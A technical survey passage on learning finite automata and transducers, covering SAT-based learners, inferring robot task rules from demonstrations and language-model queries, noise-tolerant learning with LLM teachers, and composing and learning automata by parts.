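Stan and colleagues developed the method for proving that systems of any size are safe. In their example, two tokens start at opposite ends of a track with an even number of places and always move at the same time in opposite directions. The learner looks for an automaton that accepts all starting positions, rejects positions just before a collision, and accepts the position after a move whenever it accepts the one before. Many automata could serve as a proof, and finding one is enough. One such automaton checks that an even number of places lies between the tokens, and it proves that they never collide on any track of even length.

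The learner keeps a single table and gives it to a SAT solver, which chooses the rows that will be states and fills in the blanks. If the solver finds no solution, it returns the conflicting conditions, and the learner adds the corresponding histories to the table. If some suitable DFA has n states, the learner needs at most n − 1 such extensions. Each extension can add many histories, so in the worst case the table still grows exponentially. Blanks also prevent the usual binary search on a counterexample, so the learner may have to query every position in it.

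In a test without inductive answers, this learner solved 98% of a set of separation problems in an average of 6 seconds, while L*□ solved 96% in 24 seconds. L*□ solved only 56% in the L# experiments, which had a shorter time limit, so we cannot tell from the two papers which new learner is better. On 28 verification problems, the learner solved 23 with the inductive teacher, 17 with a teacher that answered no for every unknown word, and 18 with one that always answered yes for them. On the problems that all the methods could solve, always answering yes was slightly faster than giving inductive answers.

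### Watching an agent act

A trace of an agent, such as a robot or a person, shows what it observes and does, but not its internal state. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, compare the learner to a student who watches a teacher solve an equation on a blackboard. The student sees every symbol the teacher reads and writes, but not what the teacher is thinking. They call this kind of record a policy-trajectory observation.

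The agent is a Turing machine, which has finitely many internal states and a tape that serves as its world. At each step it reads one symbol, writes a symbol in its place and moves left, moves right or stays. Its next action depends only on its state and the symbol it reads, so the agent contains a transducer whose input is the symbol read and whose output is the symbol written and the move. A trace records these inputs and outputs, so learning the agent reduces to learning a transducer from them.

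The positive theorem is that a learner can identify every such agent in the limit. The learner goes through all transducers in a fixed order and proposes the first that agrees with every trace so far. Every earlier transducer that is wrong on some possible trace eventually disagrees with an observed trace, so the learner settles on a transducer that is right on all possible traces. Without the traces, this is impossible. Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from its inputs and results alone. The theorem gives no practical method, since the search time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the agent.

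The learner is also right only about situations that the agent encounters, which the agent's own actions partly determine. If a Turing machine writes 0 and stays in place, it reads 0 next, so no trace shows what it would have done on reading 1. If the robot steers around every puddle, its log never contains w. A one-state policy that always sends it to the charger when the battery is low then fits every trace, even though the robot would go to the drying mat if it were wet. With L*, the learner could splash the robot and see what it does.

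This restriction also affects how much data the learner needs. When a log can contain any input word, Gold's 1978 algorithm has characteristic samples of polynomial size for transducers. Papazov and Flammarion prove that, for agents, no learner has characteristic samples whose total length is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states, or by any other computable function of the agent's description.

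The proof uses two agents that differ only in what they do after a certain program P stops. Each agent runs P for as many steps as there are symbols in its input. If P stops within that time, one agent writes 1 and the other writes 0. Otherwise both stop without writing an answer, and their traces are identical. An observer can therefore tell them apart only on an input at least as long as P's running time, which can be enormous even if P is short. If a program could compute a limit on the length of the characteristic samples, it could try both agents on every input up to that limit to find out whether P ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

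The theorem limits the total length of the traces but not their number. A single very long trace is enough to distinguish the two agents. Papazov and Flammarion suggest that counting examples may be a fairer measure of a learner. It is an open question whether polynomially many examples are always enough.

They also explain why ordinary state merging is unreliable on such traces. RPNI merges two nodes if nothing in the log separates them, but an agent's traces may never include the test that would. Their alternative scores each possible merge by how many states it removes in total and performs the highest-scoring merge first. A merge scores high when long stretches of matching behaviour follow the two nodes. The running time is at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of nodes. The method does not identify every transducer, even when any input can occur. However, for every computable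 function there is some Turing machine whose traces are clear enough for the method to learn the function from polynomially many examples.

This theory assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts, so it does not cover the wind that pushes the robot off course. Papazov and Flammarion do not study environments that react to the agent, which they leave for future work.

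## Learning task rules from demonstrations and a language model

The passive learners in the previous section mostly work from logs in which someone has labelled each word as allowed or forbidden. Demonstrations have no such labels, but one or two can still be enough to find the task if the learner knows how the environment works and can calculate what an expert with a given goal would do. If the task is also described in English, a language model can answer the learner's questions about the description, which can supply some of what the demonstrations leave open.

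### Why a demonstration is not a labelled example

The windy grid from the first section has 8 by 8 tiles, and the robot must avoid lava, reach a charger and, if it gets wet, dry off before recharging. The alphabet now needs l, for touching lava, in addition to w, d and r. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* uses two demonstrations. In one, the robot goes straight to a charger. The other is the run with the detour over a drying tile, but the recording stops before the robot reaches a charger.

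Neither label suits the second run, whose word is wd. It does not fulfil the task because it contains no recharge, but labelling it forbidden would suggest that the expert did something wrong. In their 2024 paper on L*LM, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that a demonstration may fall outside the language of its task because the robot slips and breaks a rule by accident, or because the trace is only the beginning of a longer run.

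The paths the expert did not take are also informative. After the slip, the robot could have gone directly from the water to a charger. An expert who only had to avoid lava and recharge would probably have done so, so the detour suggests that wr is forbidden, even though no demonstration contains wr.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) avoids this reasoning by treating every demonstration as a success. The method looks for situations that recur across demonstrations, such as a block in its final position, and treats them as sub-goals. Each state of the automaton is the set of sub-goals completed so far, and the transition probabilities reflect how often the experts chose each order. From nine demonstrations, the method learned an automaton for building two stacks of two blocks. It is fast and needs no model of the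 environment, but it would count a failed run as a success, and it cannot learn from a detour what the expert was avoiding. Each sub-goal can also occur only once in a word, so the automaton could not require the robot to dry off again after a second soaking.

### Searching for the task that explains the expert

Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) looks for a DFA that would make the expert's behaviour unsurprising, so it must predict what an expert with a given task would do. It uses the maximum causal entropy policy, which succeeds at the task with a given probability and is otherwise as random as possible. Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022), in *Specifications from Demonstrations*, chooses this policy because it minimises the worst-case number of bits needed to describe a competent agent's actions, whether or not the agent plans this way.

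For a history ξ and an action a, the policy π satisfies

ln π(a | ξ) = Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ).

The value V of a complete run is λ if the run fulfils the task and 0 otherwise. For an unfinished run, V(ξ) = ln Σₐ exp Q(ξ, a), where Q(ξ, a) is the average of V over the possible outcomes of action a, including a push from the wind. A larger λ describes a more reliable expert, and the experiments use λ = 10.

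The surprise h of a task is −ln of the probability that this policy would produce the demonstrations. Suppose, to simplify, that there is no wind after the slip and the robot has ten possible paths from the water. Nine go to a charger without drying off, and one detours to the drying tile first. If the task is only to avoid lava and recharge, all ten paths succeed and are equally likely, so the detour has probability 1/10 and adds ln 10 = 2.3 to the surprise. If the robot must also dry off, the detour has weight e¹⁰ = 22,026 and the other nine paths have weight 1 each. The detour's probability is then 99.96%, and it adds only 0.0004 to the surprise.

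The method can separate bad luck from intention because the slip itself has probability 1/32 whatever the task is. It therefore adds ln 32 ≈ 3.5 to the surprise of every candidate and does not affect which one is best.

Surprise alone would favour complicated DFAs that fit every step of the demonstrations, so DISS also counts the size of the DFA, measured by the length of its description. It minimises

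U(D) = size(D) + θ · h(D),

where θ sets the weight of the surprise. L*LM puts the weight on the size instead, which expresses the same trade-off. With θ = 1, a DFA whose description is 10 units longer scores better only if it makes the demonstrations more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

Trying every DFA would take too long, so DISS builds up a set of guessed labels:

1. A SAT-based program, of the kind described in the previous section, lists the 20 smallest DFAs that fit the labels so far. DISS picks one at random, favouring small ones.
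2. A planner computes the policy of an expert whose task is this DFA.
3. At each point where a run could have left the demonstrated path, DISS calculates whether the demonstrations would become less surprising if the alternatives were worth more or less.
4. It picks one of these points, favouring those with a large effect, and samples a path that leaves there. If the alternatives should be worth less, it takes a path that the DFA accepts and labels it forbidden. If they should be worth more, it takes a path that the DFA rejects and labels it allowed.
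5. It adds the new label and starts again.

In the grid, the first plausible candidate might be the DFA for recharging and avoiding lava. Under this task, the robot's most surprising move is leaving the water for the drying tile. DISS samples the direct path to the charger, which the DFA accepts, and labels it forbidden. The next DFA might then forbid any recharge after the robot has been wet. But an expert with that task could no longer succeed after the slip, so it would have no reason to go to the drying tile. Labelling a path with the word wdr as allowed explains the trip, and the two labels together suggest the drying rule.

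Because some of the guessed labels are wrong, DISS uses simulated annealing, which sometimes keeps a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds, DISS returns to one of the best label sets so far.

The paper tests the search with and without prior knowledge of the task. In the first test, the learner was given the rules that the robot must avoid lava and recharge, along with only the unfinished demonstration. It needed fewer than six rounds to find a DFA with a good score. In the second test, it was given no rules but received complete versions of both demonstrations. The score fell sharply at about round 15, when the learner found that no later event can make up for touching lava. In both tests it learned the drying rule and found better-scoring DFAs than two alternatives, one that tried DFAs in order of size and one that chose the departure points at random. With no prior knowledge,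 DISS took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for trying DFAs in order and 764 for random points.

The learned DFAs still differed from the intended task on some histories. In this grid, with a limit of 15 steps, an expert would behave almost identically under a learned DFA and the intended one, so the demonstrations could not distinguish them. Demonstrations in a grid without lava could not show that the task includes avoiding it. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis therefore also studies how a teacher can choose demonstrations that make the task easier to infer. DISS also depends on an accurate model of the environment. If the planner's model left out the wind, the inferred task would have to account for the step into the water.

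### Asking a language model

A person can often describe most of a task in a few sentences. L*LM combines such a description with demonstrations. It keeps the DISS loop, but in each round the DFA learner can send a language model a limited number of membership queries, such as whether water followed by recharging is a positive example. The prompt contains the description and the labels that DISS has guessed. The program constrains the model's reply to some reasoning followed by yes, no or unsure. It stores every answer and never queries a word whose label it already has.

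Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues first asked the model to write the whole DFA, but the results had little to do with the task. They also decided against having it write a program to classify words, partly because the program might contain invented rules and would be risky to run. With membership queries, the output is always a valid DFA that agrees with the given examples.

L*LM can use either L* or candidate elimination as its learner. Candidate elimination uses a SAT solver to find two of the smallest DFAs that fit the labels so far, then queries the language model on a word that they classify differently. If the model replies "unsure", this learner ignores the reply and makes another query. L* has to fill every cell of its table, so the experiment recorded "unsure" as "no".

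The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral, with the grid task and two demonstrations. The researchers varied the learner, the number of queries per round (from 0 to 32), whether the model could reply "unsure", and whether the description included the drying rule or listed it as unknown. They measured the lowest score U reached after each round and compared it with the score of the correct DFA.

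Without any queries, the search never matched the correct DFA's score within the available rounds. More queries generally gave better scores, and many runs found exactly the correct DFA. Even when the description stated all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference to candidate elimination, because labels from the demonstrations could supply the missing information, but it made L* considerably worse. Letting the model answer "unsure" helped both learners, especially L*. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then invented an answer. Candidate elimination did as well as L* or better in every setting.

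L* is more vulnerable to wrong answers because it asks about many words that matter little. One of its 17 queries for the wet-robot rule is wrdr, in which the robot recharges while wet, dries off and recharges again. Suppose the model wrongly allows this, perhaps because the robot is dry at the end. The row for wrd becomes 01, which matches no existing state. L* therefore adds a fourth state and needs five more answers, which may also be wrong, to find its transitions. DISS then has to use later rounds for labels that correct the mistake. Candidate elimination would ask about wrdr only if the two small DFAs it was comparing disagreed on it. A wrong answer would mislead it too, but it asks fewer unnecessary questions. Part of the measured gap may also come from turning "unsure" into "no" for L*, which adds more wrong answers.

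The evidence is limited to one grid, one task and one model from late 2023. The task may also have been easy for the model, since common sense suggests that a wet robot should dry off before charging. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that common sense could mislead the learner when a rule is unusual, but suggest that demonstrations can correct it.

### Stronger models still make lasting errors

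A better language model gives fewer wrong answers, but exact learning needs nearly all answers to be right. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, describe a teacher whose membership answers are sometimes wrong but whose counterexamples are always correct. Their follow-up, *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (2026), shows why repeating a question does not solve this problem. For each of a set of binary numbers, they asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether it was divisible by three. More than half of the answers were wrong for several numbers, and for those, a majority vote over more samples would be more likely to return the wrong answer.

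The CAPAL algorithm tolerates some wrong answers when it compares histories. L* gives two histories different states if their table rows differ in even one cell. CAPAL compares the model's answers for both histories over many continuations, calculates how often they would differ by chance, and separates the histories only if the answers differ clearly more often than that. If a fraction η of the answers is wrong, two histories that lead to the same state still differ on about 2η(1 − η) of the continuations, which is 9.5% for η = 0.05. CAPAL also lets counterexamples override the model's answers.

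The table shows results with GPT-4o for several ways of obtaining the answers.

| How the model answers | Wrong answers | DFAs that L* learned exactly | DFAs that CAPAL learned exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at once | 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
| After reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 57% |
| After reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 68% |
| After reasoning, with similar solved words | 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
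| Through a program it writes once | 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

These figures are close to what independent errors would produce. The chance that all 17 answers for the wet robot are correct would then be 6% at an error rate of 15.6%, 47% at 4.4% and 80% at 1.3%. The paper describes a benchmark of 200 DFAs, but every share in the table is a multiple of 1/28, and most of the results for L* match those in the 2024 paper, which used 28 textbook exercises. The table therefore probably covers only those 28, and a difference of one or two DFAs between methods means little.

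The last row contradicts a conclusion from the L*LM experiments. With the newer model, a program written from the description gave the most accurate answers and took only one call to the model. However, the program's errors are likely to follow a pattern, because a misunderstood rule affects every word it applies to. Ye and colleagues found that patterned errors did more damage than random ones, and CAPAL's comparison could also wrongly count such a pattern as a real state.

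CAPAL is guaranteed to learn the right DFA only with a perfect source of counterexamples. When the researchers made that source miss a wrong hypothesis up to 10% of the time, CAPAL still usually succeeded in 80 to 95% of runs. The grid task has no such source, so the demonstrations have to provide the counterexamples.

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) applies the method to Minecraft with a much newer model, GPT-5.5, turning instructions such as "sleep at night" into DFAs. The model answers the membership queries. For skills such as mining, running the hypothesis in the game supplies the counterexamples. For rules, one of the researchers supplied the counterexamples by hand: eight for sleeping at night, five for mining minerals only at night, and four for staying in one type of forest. The forest rule's DFA has only two states, so even a very small automaton still needed correction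 with a strong model.

Once the learned rule was correct, CEDAR's agent found a diamond and obeyed the sleep rule in all five trials, while four versions of code-writing agents never did both in five trials each. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 48 to 100% for CEDAR and 0 to 52% for each of the others.

GPT-5.5 also helps to choose the alphabet from the 1,429 symbols available in the game, and it can omit a symbol the task needs without any membership answer revealing the error. If it left d out of the wet robot's alphabet, the histories wr and wdr would both become wr, and no DFA could separate them. Chen and colleagues enlarge the alphabet and restart when a test reveals a missing symbol, but the tests may not catch every omission.

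Neither CAPAL nor CEDAR infers rules from an expert's detours, so these results do not show whether a stronger model would reduce the 5 to 15 rounds that L*LM needed. It would probably make fewer mistakes about the rules in the description, but could only guess at a rule that the description leaves out.

### Learning several small rules instead of one large one

The grid task consists of three rules, and each has a small DFA. Avoiding lava takes two states, reaching a charger takes two, and drying off before recharging takes three. A single DFA for the whole task has to track all three rules at once, which makes it harder to read and edit. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, by Niklas Lauffer and colleagues, presents a method for learning the separate DFAs directly. A history is allowed only if every DFA accepts it.

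Every component DFA must accept every allowed word, but only one has to reject each forbidden word. For example, the DFA for lava can accept wr, because the DFA for drying off rejects it. The SAT solver assigns each forbidden word to a component that rejects it, so nobody has to sort the examples by rule beforehand.

There may be no single smallest solution. A pair of three-state DFAs and a pair with two and four states may both fit the examples, and neither pair is smaller in every component. The program therefore returns every combination of sizes in which no component can shrink unless another grows. It starts with the smallest sizes, adds one state at a time, and skips any combination that is at least as large in every component as a solution it has already found.

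In one test, the examples came from an agent that had to observe two pairs of colours, each in a given order. The program found two small DFAs, one for each pair, whereas a single DFA for the same language has nine states. Further tests used randomly generated examples and a ten-minute time limit. With ten examples, the program could find up to 11 DFAs over two symbols, or 8 over four symbols. It could handle up to 190 examples when learning two DFAs over four symbols, but only 60 when learning four DFAs over two symbols. Learning a single DFA was faster, as expected, because learning several also requires a search through combinations of sizes.

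These limits were high enough for the grid task, where DISS produced fewer than 60 labelled examples. Lauffer and colleagues reran DISS with their program in place of the one that finds single DFAs. This version learned three DFAs that together matched the task exactly, while the single DFA from the original experiment allowed some histories that the task forbids. Both versions took a similar amount of time, because most of the time went into guessing labels rather than finding DFAs.

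The improvement probably comes from how the score measures size. Adding a rule to a single DFA may require extra transitions from many states, while a separate DFA for that rule adds only a few transitions. DISS gives shorter descriptions better scores, so splitting the task makes a combination of simple rules more likely to be chosen. This helps only if the real task is such a combination. The comparison covers only one task, and the user must choose the number of DFAs in advance.

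## Combining automata into one transducer

The three DFAs for the grid task each accept or reject a history, but none selects an action. A program can turn such automata into a policy by running them side by side on the same input and looking up an action for the combination of states they reach. It can also search the combined machine for histories on which separately learned automata contradict each other, and use those histories to correct the automata.

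### The product of two DFAs

Let A₁ = (Q₁, Σ, δ₁, q₁, F₁) and A₂ = (Q₂, Σ, δ₂, q₂, F₂) be DFAs over the same alphabet. Their product starts in the pair (q₁, q₂), and every symbol moves both parts:

δ((p, q), a) = (δ₁(p, a), δ₂(q, a)).

After any word, the product is in the pair of states that A₁ and A₂ reach separately. The choice of accepting pairs decides which language it accepts:

- For "A₁ and A₂", a pair (p, q) is accepting if p is in F₁ and q is in F₂.
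- For "A₁ or A₂", it is accepting if at least one of these holds.
- For "not A₁", no product is necessary. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of A₁ is enough.

The construction dates from Rabin and Scott's 1959 paper. The product of two DFAs is itself a DFA, as *Intersecting Dense Automata* (2026) points out, so it can be part of a larger product.

The grid task joins three rules with "and", and their DFAs have two, two and three states, so the product has 12 states. Two are unreachable because they would require the robot to have recharged while wet without ever having recharged. In six of the other ten, the robot has touched lava or recharged while wet, so no continuation can lead to acceptance, and a single state can replace all six. The smallest DFA for the whole task therefore has five states.

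### A policy from two facts

To obtain a transducer, the designer replaces the accepting pairs with an output function g, which assigns an action to every joint state. On each input, the transducer emits the action of the state it enters:

λ((p, q), a) = g(δ((p, q), a)).

Consider a robot with the inputs w (gets wet), d (dries off), b (battery low) and c (charged). It explores while its battery is fine. When the battery is low, it charges if it is dry and dries off if it is wet. Two automata with two states each can store what it needs to remember. The first is in state wet after w and dry after d, and ignores b and c. The second is in state low after b and fine after c, and ignores w and d. The robot starts dry with a fine battery. The product and its output function are:

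| State | Action | w | d | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, fine | explore | wet, fine | dry, fine | dry, low | dry, fine |
| wet, fine | explore | wet, fine | dry, fine | wet, low | wet, fine |
| dry, low | charge | wet, low | dry, low | dry, low | dry, fine |
| wet, low | dry off | wet, low | dry, low | wet, low | wet, fine |

On the inputs w, b, d and c, the robot explores, dries off, charges and explores again. No smaller transducer has this behaviour, because the inputs b and w separate all the states. On b, the robot charges if it was in a dry state and dries off if it was in a wet one. On w, it dries off if it was in a low state and explores if it was in a fine one.

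### Parallel and series composition

In the product, every part reads every symbol, even those it ignores. Synchronised parallel composition instead gives each part its own alphabet Σᵢ. A part may also have no transition for a symbol in some state, which means that the event cannot happen there. Henry and colleagues define the joint transitions by one rule:

(s₁, …, sₙ) —a→ (t₁, …, tₙ) if sᵢ —a→ tᵢ for every part whose alphabet contains a, and tⱼ = sⱼ for every other part.

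The two parts of the policy have the alphabets {w, d} and {b, c}, which share no symbols. Each event moves only one part, and the combined machine has the same four joint states as before.

Shared symbols let the parts restrict each other. Suppose one part reads w, d and r and allows a recharge r only when the robot is dry, while another reads b and r and allows r only when the battery is low. Together they allow r only when both conditions hold. A history is possible exactly when each part allows the sequence of symbols it reads, so wdbr is possible because the first part allows wdr and the second allows br. If the whole system blocks a recharge, an observer cannot tell which part blocked it, which makes the parts harder to learn from outside.

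In series composition, the output of one transducer, the head H, is the input of another, the tail T. Larrauri and Bloem (2021), in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines*, give the rule for an input x, where y = λ_H(s, x) is the output of the head:

- next state: (δ_H(s, x), δ_T(t, y))
- output: λ_T(t, y)

The robot's policy also fits this form. The head tracks whether the robot is wet, and for each event it emits the current wetness together with any news about the battery. The tail tracks the battery level and chooses the action. On the history wb, the head first emits "wet, no news" and the tail emits explore. The head then emits "wet, battery low", and the tail moves to the state low and emits dry off.

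*Automata Cascades* (Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo, 2022) studies longer chains, called cascades, in which each part reads the original input and the outputs of all earlier parts. The wetness and battery automata are flip-flops, which store one bit and can set it, reset it or leave it unchanged. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that cascades of flip-flops and certain parts based on group theory, such as counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps, can reproduce every automaton. In an example from *Automata Cascades*, an agent must collect either steel or all three of wood, iron and fire before it uses a factory, and each of these five steps has its own flip-flop. If the task changes to require 13 pieces of wood, a designer replaces the wood flip-flop with a counter and adjusts the condition in the factory part.

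Outputs flow in one direction in all these chains. If two Mealy machines feed each other, each may need the other's output before it can produce its own. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration* (2025) avoids this problem by using Moore machines, whose outputs respond to an input one step later. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) treats series and parallel composition without loops as special cases of one operation, which also covers transducers with random transitions. The probability of a joint step is the product of the two parts' step probabilities.

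### One automaton per action

The designer of the wetness and battery automata knew which facts mattered. A learner that sees only inputs and actions does not know this, but it can always split a policy by action. Each action gets a DFA that accepts the histories after which the policy takes that action. Koenders and Moerman (2024) use this split in *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* because it works for any transducer and because observing the action taken after a history shows whether each DFA should accept that history.

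The DFA for explore needs two states, because only the battery matters. The DFA for charge needs four. It accepts only in the joint state "dry, low", but it must distinguish the other three because b leads to acceptance only from "dry, fine", and d does so only from "wet, low". The DFA for dry off also needs four states, for similar reasons. The product of the three DFAs has 2 · 4 · 4 = 32 possible states, but only four are reachable, because the wetness and battery level together determine the state of each DFA.

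The table compares the two splits with two machines from the literature.

| Machine and parts | States in all parts | Possible joint states | Reachable joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy, by wetness and battery | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot's policy, by action | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 32 | 4 |
| Cycle of three outputs, by output | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 27 | 6 |
| Eight-bit register, by bit | 8 · 16 = 128 | 4,294,967,296 | 2,048 |

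In the cycle, an example from Koenders and Moerman, one input steps through three outputs and another reverses the direction. The register, from *Learning Product Automata* (Moerman, 2017), has a head that moves along a row of bits and can flip the current one. It outputs the whole row. The part for one bit only has to track that bit and the head's position.

How much a split saves depends on how much each part has to track. The register's parts are small because no bit affects another, while the action DFAs are large because charging and drying off both depend on everything the robot remembers. Splitting by wetness and battery saves nothing with two facts, but with ten independent facts the parts would have 20 states in total, and their product would have 1,024. If some action depended on all ten facts, its DFA alone could need 1,024 states.

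### Clashes and gaps between actions

A set of action DFAs defines a valid policy only if, after every history, exactly one DFA accepts. Koenders and Moerman call such a set component-consistent. The correct DFAs always meet this condition, since the policy takes one action at a time, but separately learned ones may not.

Suppose a learner has the correct DFAs for explore and dry off, but its DFA for charge has only two states and accepts whenever the battery is low. A program searches the product of the three DFAs from its initial state, shortest histories first, and counts how many DFAs accept in each joint state. After wb, both charge and dry off accept, so at least one of them is wrong. The learner queries the policy on wb and gets dry off, so wb is a counterexample for the charge DFA. Binary search shows that the continuation b separates w from ε, and the charge DFA grows to three states.

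This DFA no longer accepts after wb, but it now treats all wet histories alike, whether the battery is low or not. The next search reaches wbd, after which no DFA accepts. The policy charges after wbd, so wbd is another counterexample for the charge DFA. It shows that wb and w need different states, and adding the missing state brings the DFA to its correct size of four. Neither repair used an equivalence query. Moerman suggested this kind of search in 2017, and Koenders and Moerman built it into their learner.

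The check cannot find every mistake. If the charge DFA accepts whenever the battery is low and the dry-off DFA accepts nothing, exactly one DFA accepts after every history, so the check passes, but the robot recharges while wet. Finding this error still takes an equivalence query or a test.

Filling clashes and gaps with a default action would hide errors that the search could have repaired. Giantamidis and Tripakis tried a default in one of their passive methods, which writes each output as a binary code and learns one DFA per bit. If explore is 00, charge is 01 and dry off is 10, a clash between charge and dry off produces the invalid code 11. Their program replaces invalid codes with the first valid output, so a wet robot with a low battery would go exploring. For random machines with 50 states and 25 outputs, this method learned products with 8,925 states on average and got no test trace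 completely right. Their log was a characteristic sample for the whole machine but not necessarily for each bit, because it might show the difference between two states in only one of the bits where they differ. A second method merged states only when the DFAs for all the bits allowed it, and learned every machine exactly.

The time needed to search the full product grows exponentially with the number of actions. This is hard to avoid for arbitrary DFAs. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) recounts that Kozen showed in 1977 that deciding whether a set of DFAs all accept some common word is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. The exactly-one condition is easier, because a program can check it in two steps without building the full product.

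The first step is to look for clashes in the product of each pair of DFAs. Ten DFAs with ten states each form 45 pairs, whose products have 4,500 states in total, while the product of all ten DFAs has ten billion. If there are no clashes, the second step is to find gaps by counting. There are 4³ = 64 histories of three events. The explore DFA accepts 36 of them, the dry-off DFA 12 and the three-state charge DFA 14. No two DFAs accept the same history, so the total of 62 means that two are missing, wbd and bwd. A program can compute these counts from the transition tables without listing the histories. If the total equals the number of histories for every length up to the combined number of states in the DFAs, it does so for all lengths.

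### How the product grows

A product of k parts with n states each can have up to nᵏ joint states. Running it still takes little memory, because the robot only has to store the current state of each part. The size matters when a program has to search the product, minimise it or generate tests from it.

Correct parts of a minimal transducer reach no more joint states than the transducer has, if each part is the smallest automaton for its share of the output. Incorrect parts can reach many more, because their state changes are no longer coordinated. With the three-state charge DFA, the robot's product has five reachable states instead of four. While Moerman's program was learning a 202-state circuit as eight parts, one of its hypotheses had 58,128 reachable states. A teacher who knows the circuit could still check a hypothesis that large, but a program that generates tests from it may not be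 able to.

Small parts can also reduce the data a learner needs. Ishigami and Tani showed in 1997 that the number of random examples needed to learn a DFA with n states and k symbols is proportional to k · n · log n. For cascades, Ronca and colleagues prove that the number grows at most in proportion to the number of parts times the complexity of the most complex part, ignoring logarithmic factors. A cascade of 20 flip-flops can have 1,048,576 joint states, but the data needed to learn it depends mainly on the 20 parts. The theorem does not limit the computing time needed to find the parts.

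### Properties that carry over

Some properties of the parts hold for the whole machine. A reset word is an input sequence that leads to the same state from every starting state. Fernau and Rystsov (2026), in *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata*, show that a product has a reset word exactly when both parts do. Its shortest reset word is at least as long as the longer of the parts' shortest reset words and at most as long as the sum of their lengths. In the robot's policy, d resets the wetness and c resets the battery, so dc resets the whole machine. If both sensors reported at once, as in another product that Fernau and Rystsov study, a single step with d and c together would reset it.

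Combining minimal automata can produce a machine that is not minimal, as the 12-state product for the grid task shows. In a series, even a tail that is minimal on its own can be larger than necessary, because it reads only words that the head can emit. Larrauri and Bloem use this fact to find the smallest replacement for the tail. They also study how to find a tail that, combined with a given head, makes the whole series behave as required. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such a tail exists, but for some heads every suitable tail is exponentially large.

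Whether combined enforcers obey all their rules can depend on how they are connected. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* studies enforcers that hold back events and release the longest prefix that obeys a rule. In one parallel arrangement, the system releases a history only when both enforcers would release all of it, and this works for any two regular rules. Connecting enforcers in series can break a rule. For example, if the first enforcer releases only even numbers of events and the second only multiples of three, then after five events the first has released four and the second has passed on three of them, which breaks the first rule. A series does work if the first rule is a safety rule, meaning that every prefix of an allowed history is also allowed, because the second enforcer can then shorten the history without breaking the first rule. The rule against recharging while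 wet is a safety rule, so its enforcer can come first.

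## Learning the parts separately

If a system consists of several parts, a learner can build a small automaton for each part instead of one for the whole. For ten independent two-state parts, like those in the previous section, and ten input symbols, Rivest and Schapire's method needs at most about 10.5 million membership queries to learn the 1,024-state product, but at most 420 to learn the parts separately. These bounds exclude the search through counterexamples.

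The learner can usually query only the whole system, so it has to turn each question about a part into a question about the whole, and then work out the part's answer from the reply. The methods differ in how they do this and in what information about the parts they need beforehand.

### One learner per output

The easiest case is a system with several outputs at once. Suppose the robot from the previous section has one light that is on while it is wet and another that is on while its battery is low. Moerman runs a separate learner for each light. Every query goes to the whole robot, and each learner keeps only the answer for its own light. Each learner has to find two states, while a single learner for both lights would have to find all four combinations.

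When every learner has a hypothesis, the program combines the hypotheses into a product and asks a single equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, at least one light differs from its prediction. The program passes the counterexample to the learners for those lights, and the others keep their hypotheses, so every counterexample improves at least one part. The user must know beforehand how to divide the output, but doesn't need to know which inputs affect which light.

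The n-bit register from the previous section has n · 2ⁿ states, while its n parts have 2n states each, or 2n² in total. The table compares Moerman's learner with TTT, which learned each machine as a whole. The last three machines are benchmark circuits. The input counts include resets and the random tests that replaced equivalence queries.

| Machine | States | Parts | Membership queries, parts | Membership queries, whole | All inputs, parts | All inputs, whole |
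|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit register | 2,048 | 8 | 3,289 | 34,024 | 41,732 | 651,678 |
| mark1 | 202 | 8 | 13,027 | 15,192 | 117,735 | 252,874 |
| keyb | 41 | 2 | 12,464 | 6,024 | 153,809 | 265,805 |
| ex3 | 28 | 2 | 1,133 | 878 | 9,042 | 91,494 |

The saving on the register grows with its size. Increasing the register from seven bits to eight raised the number of membership queries by 58% for the parts and by 133% for the whole. The circuits gained much less because their output bits depend on each other. On keyb, learning the parts separately took fewer inputs in total but about twice as many membership queries as learning the whole machine. This doubling is roughly the worst case for two learners, since learning the whole machine also reveals both parts.

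The hypothesis with 58,128 reachable states, mentioned in the previous section, came from mark1. Each part only grows during learning, but the number of reachable states in their product may rise far above the correct number and then fall.

Rivest and Schapire had already used this split without describing it as a separate method. By combining it with running the automaton in reverse, they reduced one example from about 10¹⁹ states to 54. Moerman also tried reversing the circuits, but all except one became much larger.

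### One part per action

A policy usually emits a single action. Koenders and Moerman represent each action as a separate binary output, which is 1 when the policy takes that action and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, OL*, needs no knowledge of the parts. It doesn't even need a list of the possible actions, because it adds each action when it first appears.

OL* keeps one observation table for all the parts. To build the part for an action, it replaces that action with 1 throughout the table and every other action with 0. L* adds a state whenever a complete row is new, whereas OL* adds one only if the row of zeros and ones is new for at least one action.

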